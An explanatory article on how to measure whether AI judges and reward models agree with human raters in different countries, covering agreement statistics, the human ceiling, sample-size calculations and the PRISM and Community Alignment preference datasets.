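# Do AI judges agree with raters outside the United States? What cross-national preference datasets show

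## What is an AI judge, and why might it matter where its human raters live?

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Developers use AI judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. To check a judge, they have people rate a sample of the same outputs and count how often the judge agrees with them. The result depends on who those people are. A judge that usually agrees with raters in Ohio may agree less often with raters in South Korea or Nigeria, and the size of that gap matters to anyone who relies on the judge's scores there.

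### How judges and reward models work

AI judges most often compare two responses. The judge's prompt contains a user's question, the two responses and instructions, and its output ends with a verdict that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an early and influential set of instructions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. These tell the model to act impartially, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, disregard the order and length of the responses, and write a short explanation before the verdict. They do not define helpfulness, so in close cases the verdict depends on whatever notion of it the model learned in training.

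Telling a model to ignore the order of the responses does not always work. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. They therefore ran every comparison twice, with the responses swapped, and counted a win only if the same response won both times. A judge can also grade one response at a time on a scale of 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, but it can miss small differences between responses.

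To build a reward model, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs, each of which holds two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The trained model scores each response separately, and the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, points out that a pairwise judge instead receives both responses together.

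The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, and exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make −log P as small as possible for the responses that people chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives this step by step. A pair adds 0.13 to this penalty if the chosen response already leads by 2, but it adds 2.13 and causes a larger correction if the rejected response leads by 2.

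This formula treats disagreement between raters only as uncertainty. Suppose 100 people label the same pair, with 70 choosing A and 30 choosing B. The penalty is smallest when the formula gives A a probability of 70%, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The reward model then ranks A above B every time, and its scores don't show whether the 30 dissenters clicked carelessly or all came from one country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the source of the labels (ordinary annotators, experts, another AI system) determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

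### Ranking models and training them

Judges and reward models are used for model evaluation and preference-based alignment, according to *FairJudge* (2026). An early public example of evaluation, the simpler use, is *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard listed models' ratings based on 42,000 anonymous human votes alongside their scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 graded the answers.

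The scores matter more in training, where they change how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of its starting version. The cycle often repeats for thousands of batches of prompts or more.

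An AI judge can replace the human rater at the start of this process. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and picks the better response according to those principles. Its choices become the preference pairs, and the rest of the training runs as before. Developers now also use judges to grade responses against a checklist for each prompt, and use the grades as the training reward.

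Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but a good deal of bias. However, human data can have little bias only with respect to the people who supplied it. An AI judge that leans towards one country's tastes would repeat that bias across its labels, and training could carry it into the responses that users everywhere receive.

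### Validation by human agreement

The usual check on an AI judge is its agreement with a rater pool, the group of people whose ratings serve as the reference. The figure that later work quotes most readily comes from Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, which cover eight categories, from writing and role-play to maths and coding. About 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers for at least 20 questions each and cast about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 also judged the answers. The researchers defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly selected labeler gave the same vote on a randomly selected question.

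On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the labelers 85% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 81% of the time. The claim of "over 80% agreement" on general chat comes from numbers like these, which exclude all ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped. This removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a labeler. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the labelers and 63% between labelers, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4's small lead does not mean it is the better rater, because a judge that sides with the majority matches individual labelers more often than they match each other.

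Agreement also depended on how closely matched the two models were, rising from about 70% when they were close in strength to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. Most people can tell a good answer from a broken one, so judge and rater disagree mainly when both answers are competent, and that is where taste and values can influence the verdict most. When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. Labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, so in many of the remaining disagreements both verdicts were probably defensible.

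Zheng and colleagues describe the labelers as students from more than ten universities but do not name their countries. They also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found 87% agreement when ties were excluded, but they identify those voters only by 2,114 IP addresses. These results therefore don't show how often GPT-4 would agree with raters from any particular country. Datasets such as PRISM, which record where each rater lives, make that comparison possible.

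The GPT-4 of 2023 is long out of date, but researchers still use the same procedure. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behavior in AI systems, six annotators labeled whether responses broke a given rule. They agreed with the judge on 86.7% of labels and with each other on 88.9%. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and calls a judge human-like if its average kappa with humans is within one standard deviation of the average between humans.

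Agreement between AI judges and human raters varies widely by task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an AI judge scored participants' submissions with the same rubrics. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and theirs (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. A judge cannot reasonably be expected to match raters better than they match each other. This limit, known as the human ceiling, can be low on subjective tasks. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) still cite the 80% figure for general chat, but warn that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise.

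A judge can also agree closely with human raters for the wrong reason. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. One test asked each judge to choose the safer of two versions of a response, identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time. If most of the safe responses in a validation set happen to contain apologies, a judge that merely favors apologies will agree well with human raters there, but that agreement will not carry over to a set without apologies. Across the 11 judges, those that agreed more closely with humans were not reliably more resistant to superficial changes like this one.

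### One question, two honest raters

An AI judge can also agree less with human raters when the responses stay the same and only the raters change. In an invented example, a 34-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should accept a good job offer in a city five hours away, given that her parents are in their late seventies and her father has begun to forget things.

Response A encourages her to take the job. It suggests a paid carer, a weekly call and a visit every month, and reminds her that her parents would probably not want her to give up her career. Response B advises her to stay for now. It suggests asking the employer about remote work and talking to her siblings about sharing the care, and it treats her wish to be near her parents as a good reason in itself.

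A rater in Ohio reads both answers carefully and prefers A because it takes the woman's own life seriously. An equally careful rater in Daegu, South Korea, prefers B because A seems to treat her parents as a logistical problem. Many people in each country would disagree with their compatriot, and the example assumes only that the proportions choosing A and B differ between the two countries.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters in Ohio choose A, and 40 of 100 in Daegu do. A judge that picks A agrees with 70% of the first pool and 40% of the second. A developer who validated the judge in Ohio would call it right on this question, while one who validated it in Daegu would call it wrong. If the judge picked B instead, it would agree with 30% in Ohio and 60% in Daegu, so neither verdict matches the majority in both places. If developers also used the Ohio ratings to train a reward model, the chatbot would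 learn to write more responses like A, and the woman would get that advice wherever she lived.

### Three reasons why agreement can fall

Different values are one reason agreement drops. They are the only reason in the case above, where both raters understood the question and took care but weighed duty and independence differently. A more capable judge would not close this gap. Someone has to decide whose preferences the judge should follow, or have it apply different standards for different users.

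A judge can also disagree with raters because it knows their language less well. For example, in an exchange held entirely in Korean, response A might slip halfway through from polite speech to blunt speech. Korean raters would notice at once and mark it down. The judge, which has learned from far less Korean text than English, would miss the slip and pick A. The raters in Daegu might have agreed with it about the advice itself. A judge with better Korean would help, and so might a careful translation of the exchange into English.

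Noisier ratings can lower a judge's agreement with raters even where values and language play no part. Raters in one pool may work from badly translated instructions, or hurry because the pay per item is low. Suppose a judge agrees with careful raters on 85% of pairs, and 30% of the votes in a second pool are coin flips. Its agreement with that pool falls to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 75%, although the careful raters in both pools have the same preferences. More raters per item, or better instructions, would recover much of the difference.

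All three reasons lower the agreement figure, and they can act together, so a lower figure for Korean raters doesn't show which of them is responsible. To support a claim about values, a study also has to show that the Korean raters agree with one another and that the judge understood what it read.

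## How can a loss of agreement between countries be measured?

Suppose an AI judge agrees with American raters on 70% of preference pairs and with raters in another country on 62%, an agreement loss of 8 points. Differences in values or language, noisy ratings, harder pairs or a sample too small to be reliable can all produce such a loss. The loss can also depend on the statistic used, because some measures of agreement change when only the mix of items changes.

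### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a rater give the same answer. It works well for preference pairs in shuffled order, where "first" and "second" are about equally common answers. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of a set of responses are safe, a judge that labels everything safe will agree with a careful rater 90% of the time and miss every unsafe response. Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench, for example, was lower when ties were included. Figures from two countries are therefore comparable only if both studies treat ties the same way.

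Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the rater each assigned answers at random while keeping their own proportions of each answer. The judge that calls everything safe has a p_o of 0.9 and a p_e of 0.9, so its kappa is 0. In a balanced two-way choice, p_e is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2p_o − 1. An agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of 0.40, and 62% gives 0.24.

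Raw agreement and kappa use different scales, so a kappa can look alarming beside a raw figure from the same data. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement of 0.83 between judges and medical experts across 13 studies. It also cites one study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one dominant category. That may be right, but 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60 even on a two-way task with perfectly balanced categories.

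Kappa is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge agrees with raters on 90% of items in each of two countries. In one country, the judge and the raters each call half of the responses unsafe, and kappa is 0.80. In the other, they each call 10% unsafe, which raises p_e to 0.82 and lowers kappa to 0.44. Statisticians call this difference in kappa despite equal raw agreement the kappa paradox. A study that compares countries should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each answer.

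On a common scale, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and one of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that such fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective tasks with culturally varied raters. They cite typical kappas between human raters of 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preference tests. By that standard, a judge with a kappa of 0.40 on preference pairs agrees with human raters about as well as another person would.

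### Correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

When raters give scores instead of choosing between two responses, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together but is unaffected by a constant difference between them. A judge that scores every response two points lower than Korean raters do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore adds the average size of the deviation and a kappa for the pass/fail decision. Correlation may be all a developer needs for ranking models. A constant offset matters a great deal when blocking responses below a safety threshold, though, and correlation won't reveal one that exists in only one country. *Judge's Verdict* uses correlation only as a first screen, then compares a judge's kappa with the 0.801 that its human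 annotators reached among themselves.

Correlation also depends on how many ratings go into each average. The mean of ten ratings is less noisy than the mean of three, so the same judge will usually correlate better with it. If a study has ten American raters per item and three in country C, part of any agreement loss will come from the difference in the number of raters.

Krippendorff's alpha has the form

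α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the disagreement to expect if all the ratings were shuffled across items. It works with any number of raters, with categories or scores, and with gaps in the data, which suits crowdsourced datasets in which nobody rates everything. To compute D_e, however, it pools all the ratings, as if the raters were interchangeable. That is reasonable within one country's pool. Between a judge and a rater, or between two countries, it counts a difference in how often each side uses an answer as extra disagreement.

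For example, suppose a judge flags 30% of responses as unsafe and a rater flags 10%, all of them also flagged by the judge. They agree on 80% of items. Kappa, which uses each side's own flagging rate to calculate chance agreement, is 0.41, while alpha is about 0.38. The difference between kappa and alpha is small here but grows as the flagging rates become less similar. For this reason, Wong and colleagues extend Cohen's kappa to two rater pools, comparing each rating from one pool with each rating of the same item from the other.

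*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) computed correlation, kappa and alpha between several judges and human raters. The three measures showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into why a judge and the humans disagreed. To explain the disagreement, researchers need further data, starting with how well the raters agree among themselves.

### The human ceiling

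Suppose that two American raters agree with each other on 75% of pairs and two raters in C on 66%. With κ = 2p − 1, the human ceilings are 0.50 and 0.32. Dividing the judge's kappa by the ceiling is a simple way to allow for it, and gives 0.80 for the United States and 0.75 for C. By this measure, most of the 8-point gap comes from noise among C's raters. With a ratio of 0.80 in C, the judge would have reached 62.8% agreement there, less than a point above its actual 62%.

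Plain division corrects too much, though. Noise in both raters' answers lowers their agreement with each other, while only one rater's noise lowers agreement between a judge and a rater. If C's raters shared the Americans' preferences exactly but answered 20% of pairs by flipping a coin, kappa between two of them would be multiplied by 0.8 twice, falling from 0.50 to 0.32, the ceiling in the example. Kappa between the judge and a rater would be multiplied by 0.8 only once, falling from 0.40 to 0.32, which corresponds to a drop in agreement from 70% to 66%. The remaining 4 points of the judge's drop need another explanation.

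Dividing by the square root of the ceiling avoids this error. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction for correlations in 1904, and Wong and colleagues apply it to kappa. They mention plain division as an alternative for cases such as comparing a crowd with experts. The full correction also divides by the square root of the judge's own consistency, but that term doesn't change the comparison if the same judge scores the same text for both countries.

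| | US raters | Raters in C |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a rater | 70% | 62% |
| Two raters agree with each other | 75% | 66% |
| Judge's kappa | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Human ceiling (kappa between raters) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Kappa divided by ceiling | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Kappa divided by square root of ceiling | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The ceiling set by agreement within each country can matter a lot in real data. Wong and colleagues published 4 million judgments of facial expressions in videos, for which raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled the same clips with emotions. For awe, the kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but it was also only 0.12 within each city, and the corrected figure was 0.69. For contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur were fairly consistent within each city but applied the label to different clips. The kappa was 0.45 within Mexico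 City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them, which is no better than chance.

A low ceiling can have several causes. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), a guide to collecting ratings responsibly, warns that low agreement between raters can come from a subjective task, poor instructions or unsuitable raters. C might have careless raters or two regions with firm, opposing views, and the correction treats both as noise. Asking the same people to rate some items again a week later would help distinguish the two, because careless raters will contradict themselves and people with firm views mostly won't.

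### Same items, separate items, translated items

In a shared-item design, raters in every country see the same prompts and the same candidate responses. If the judge then agrees less with one country's raters, the whole difference lies in the ratings, because the items and the judge's verdicts are the same for every country. This is the only one of the three designs that isolates the rater's country, though "country" here stands for everything that differs between the pools. Wong and colleagues kept the videos, the platform and the rating template the same in all three cities, and the kappa between raters for the label "contemplation" was still 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. They could attribute that spread to the rater pools, but not specifically to culture, recruitment or pay (about $12, $20 and $14 an hour).

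In many datasets, each country rates its own items, often because participants write their own prompts. A difference in agreement between countries may then come from the items as well as the raters. Judges agree with people far more often when one response is clearly better, as the MT-Bench results showed. Suppose that a judge agrees with raters in every country on 95% of these clear pairs and 65% of close ones. If half of the American pairs are clear but only a fifth of country C's are, agreement will be 80% in the United States and 71% in C, even though the raters behave identically. Researchers can adjust for recorded features of the items, such as topic or the quality gap between the responses, but not for unrecorded ones.

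An English-only study in Nigeria or India reaches only people who read English comfortably, and they may differ from their neighbors in education and income. Translating the items lets people rate in their own language, but it changes the language along with the country. The translator may lose a joke or turn a polite refusal into a rude one, and the judge may read the target language less well than English. To tell these effects apart, a researcher can have the judge score both versions of each item and see which verdicts match the country's raters better. Bilingual raters who score both versions can show whether the translation changed people's preferences. Without such checks, lower agreement on translated items supports a claim only about country and language combined.

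### How many raters a study needs

Even a well-designed comparison can be too small. For two percentages p₁ and p₂, the number of independent ratings needed in each country is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means a study of this size would detect a real gap four times out of five. For 65% against 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 preference pairs per country. Detecting a gap half as large, 62.5% against 60%, would take about four times as many.

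Those 1,470 ratings have to be independent, and they rarely are, because one person usually rates dozens of pairs. A rater with unusual taste, or one who skims, pulls all of them in the same direction. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per rater, and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With 50 pairs per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the study needs about 5,060 pairs per country, from about 100 raters. Adding more pairs per rater reduces the number of raters needed by less and less. At this ρ, a study needs at least about 74 raters per country, however many pairs each one rates. If ρ is 0.10, a study with 50 pairs per rater needs about 8,660 pairs per country, from 173 raters.

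Ratings of the same item are also correlated. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots that yield to pressure from users, applies the same formula to the number of raters per item. If two raters' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second rater to every item reduces the variance of the result by only a quarter. Having both countries rate the same items recovers some of this loss, because each item's difficulty affects both countries' results and partly cancels out when they are compared.

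Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores raters' habits. They resampled a part of the DICES safety ratings in which 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations. Each simulation compared two artificial models, one that reproduced the human ratings and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation ignored which rater gave which answer, and 0.045 when it kept each rater's answers together. In a set of toxicity ratings collected in batches of 20 comments, keeping each rater's answers together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant accuracy result from 500 to 2,500. The study compared models rather than countries, but a comparison of countries also depends on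 a limited number of raters with their own habits.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concluded that many human evaluations of language systems were too small to detect the differences they were designed to find. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies of 100 documents with three judgments per summary and found that statistical power dropped sharply when only a few annotators supplied the judgments. A study with 5,000 votes from 15 people in Kenya therefore provides much less evidence about Kenyans than the number of votes suggests.

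### Separating raters, items and countries

A multilevel model is a regression that estimates these sources of variation together. To study a judge, a researcher can record for each rating whether the judge agreed with it, and then fit

logit P(judge agrees with rater r on item i) = α + β × C(r) + u(r) + v(i)

The logit turns a probability into a number without upper or lower limits. C(r) is 1 if the rater lives in country C and 0 if they live in the United States, so β is the agreement loss. The term u(r) is the rater's own tendency to agree with the judge, and v(i) is how easy the item is.

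Overlapping ratings make it possible to separate these terms. If a rater disagrees with the judge on items where other raters agree with it, the estimate of u(r) falls. If almost everyone disagrees with the judge on one item, the estimate of v(i) falls. The model treats raters as a sample from a larger population, so β is well established only if C's raters as a group differ by more than the choice of individual raters would explain. The uncertainty in β therefore depends on the number of raters as well as the number of ratings. When each country rates its own items, no item links the two pools, and the estimate of β depends on the assumption that the two sets of items are equally difficult on average.

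Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted models of this type to safety ratings. Their data covered 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated by 60 to 104 of 252 raters in the United States and India. A model with only a term for each rater and a term for each conversation accounted for 59% of the variation, split almost equally between the two. Safety ratings probably cluster by rater more than preference pairs do, because a rater can be strict about safety in general, which has no equivalent when choosing the better of two shuffled responses. A ρ of 0.05 may therefore be much too low for safety studies.

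The models that Homan and colleagues report include race, gender, age and education but not country. They do include the phase of data collection. The first two phases used American and Indian raters on 990 conversations, while the third used only Americans on 350 new ones with a higher share of unsafe content. A difference between the phases could therefore come from the raters or from the conversations. An average can also hide opposite effects. In these models, race alone made little clear difference to the ratings, but South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women were more likely.

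### Is country the right unit?

If groups within a country differ that much, the country may be the wrong thing to compare. Researchers who study values have disagreed about this for years. Fischer and Schwartz reported in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations shape people's values more strongly than religions that cross borders or demographic differences within a nation. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined the question for language models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*.

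One study used the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. It put the survey's questions on values and opinions to 10 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. Each respondent's alignment score is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the model's, as a fraction of the scale's length, averaged over the questions. The score isn't corrected for chance, and an answer in the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to answer near the middle, had the two highest average scores. Differences between groups are more informative here than the scores.

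Respondents in Sweden were closest to the models and those in Bulgaria furthest away, with a difference of 0.09 between them on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups divided by a single characteristic, such as income, education, age or religion, differed by at most 0.05, the gap between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. To test whether countries differed only because of their demographics, such as their share of graduates, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to match the demographic mix of the whole survey. The spread between countries hardly changed.

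They then tested how well a respondent's background predicted the alignment score. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics explained together. On the 21 questions about basic values, such as the importance of tradition or adventure, country explained a much smaller share for most of the models. The full set also covers topics like adoption by gay couples, climate policy and European unification, where national politics and media probably have more influence. Country may therefore matter more when raters judge a chatbot's answer about immigration than when they judge its advice to a shy person.

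The European results are only indirect evidence of how well a judge would agree with raters in these countries. A model's answer to a survey question can differ from its verdict on two chatbot responses, and the models answered only in English. All the respondents lived in Europe or Israel, so the survey can't show how much country would matter between, say, the United States and Nigeria.

If researchers studying judges record only raters' nationality, a gap between the United States and country C may partly reflect the age or education of the people who signed up in each place. Recording those characteristics and adding them to the multilevel model would show how much of the gap remains. Country would still describe a rater only loosely, since Wightman and colleagues could explain at most 43% of the variation between respondents even with country and all 15 characteristics together.

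## What do the large multi-country preference datasets record, and what do they miss?

PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, links every rating to the rater's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and country of residence. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Community Alignment, a larger dataset that Meta researchers released later, covers only five countries, but 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

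### How PRISM works

Participants signed up in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first completed a survey in which they described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot and used a slider to rate the importance of different qualities in its answers. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness had average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Participants were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, where the average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

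The researchers then asked each person to hold six live conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two about a subject on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. The participant typed an opening prompt, and up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered it. The participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses to each later message, and the participant scored both. The researchers did not define a good response, because they wanted people's own opinions.

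Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations with the models. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which newer systems have since surpassed. The researchers told the models to use at most 50 words so that length would not sway the raters, but responses averaged 89 words.

A researcher comparing a judge with these raters has to turn the scores into preference pairs. Four scores for an opening prompt give six pairs, but some of the gaps will be a point or two, which means little on a slider without numbers. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked the models. Only 8,011 of the 27,172 rated messages opened a conversation. The others compare two responses from the same model, which were more alike and received closer scores, so a judge will probably agree with the raters less often on them. If participants in one country held longer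 conversations, agreement there could be lower even if their preferences matched the Americans'.

### Everyone writes their own prompts

PRISM participants chose what to talk about, and people from different places chose somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted the topic. About 11% of the links they tested were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The countries therefore differ in the prompts people wrote as well as in who rated the responses.

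Almost every item in PRISM also has a single rater, so nobody can calculate a human ceiling for each country. Some participants happened to write nearly identical prompts. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People within such groups still rated the responses differently, so at least part of the disagreement in PRISM comes from the raters themselves, but groups of 14 are far too small to compare countries.

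### Do model rankings differ between regions?

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, each of whom had held equal numbers of the three conversation types. They counted how often each model beat each other model, then applied a method related to Google's PageRank, in which a win against a strong model counts for more. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Meta's Llama 7B was seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those from Africa.

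These are large moves in a list of 21, but the groups behind them are small. PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and the ranking left some of them out. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole dataset, the results were too noisy to show a clear order among the top 10 models. Some of the regional differences could easily be sampling noise too.

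The rankings also changed with the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Balancing the three types of conversation removes part of this effect, but people in one region may still have picked more controversial subjects than people in another.

### What happens when a small group chooses for everyone

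Kirk and colleagues also simulated a few people choosing a chatbot for a whole population. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the full sample than groups of 100 drawn from all its members.

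Groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose slightly differently from mixed groups. The models they chose suited the sample as a whole better but suited non-White participants worse. An average over all raters can therefore hide a loss for a minority, and the same could happen to Mexican or Israeli raters in a mostly American pool.

No single model would have been most people's first choice. The model that Americans most often rated highest in an opening turn won 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four responses. The researchers ran this simulation only within the United States and within the United Kingdom, so it does not show how much worse off people elsewhere would be if Americans chose the model.

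### Nine participants born in India

Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender only for the United States and the United Kingdom. Even these samples had to be rebalanced, which left 230 Americans and 243 Britons. The American group still had too many White participants, and the British group had too few people over 65.

Elsewhere, the researchers opened separate studies wherever Prolific had eligible workers, who had to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Some Prolific profiles were wrong or out of date, however, and 179 participants (12%) reported in the survey that they had been born in one country and lived in another. The two ways of counting give quite different pictures of some countries:

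| Country | Participants born there | Participants living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 340 |
| South Africa | 91 | 86 |
| New Zealand | 64 | 77 |
| Australia | 65 | 72 |
| Mexico | 69 | 67 |
| Chile | 63 | 65 |
| Israel | 47 | 61 |
| Canada | 50 | 54 |
| Spain | 19 | 18 |
| Japan | 9 | 11 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 |

None of the nine participants born in India, and none of the 19 born in Nigeria, reported living there. The dataset has only 18 residents of Asia, 11 in Japan and 7 in South Korea. The regional rankings group participants by place of birth, so Llama 7B's fall "in Asia" mostly reflects the preferences of people who had left. Emigrants may keep many of the preferences they grew up with, but a developer who wants to know how well a judge works for users in India needs raters who live there.

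A rough calculation shows what differences between countries PRISM's samples can detect. Its raters supplied a median of 19 comparisons each. If the correlation between ratings by the same person is 0.05, the design effect is 1.9, and a study needs about 147 raters in each country to detect a 5-point loss in agreement, from 65% to 60%. Because the American sample is large, the other country needs only about 92. Only the United Kingdom has that many, though South Africa comes close. Detecting a 10-point loss, from 70% to 60%, would take only about 20 raters in the other country. Eight countries besides the United States have that many, but Spain, the largest sample in continental Europe, falls just short. All these figures assume that the pairs are equally difficult in both countries.

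*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes PRISM as heavily skewed towards Western and highly educated people, with over 40% of participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. The share is 48% by country of residence, and about 59% of participants have a university degree. Nearly all the text is in English, so PRISM can't show how a judge's agreement with raters changes with language.

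### Why similar responses hide disagreement

Raters in two countries can look alike in a preference dataset because they were never offered responses on which they differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, both groups must choose among those, and their choices don't show who would have preferred a religious reply.

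To find out how often this happens, the researchers used two dimensions of cultural values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values, such as religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, with secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other contrasts survival values, which put economic and physical security first, with self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, equality and a say in political decisions.

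Developers usually produce candidate responses by sampling, where the model picks each next word at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models, at a temperature of 1. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because responses can differ in wording without differing in values. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four sampled answers all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

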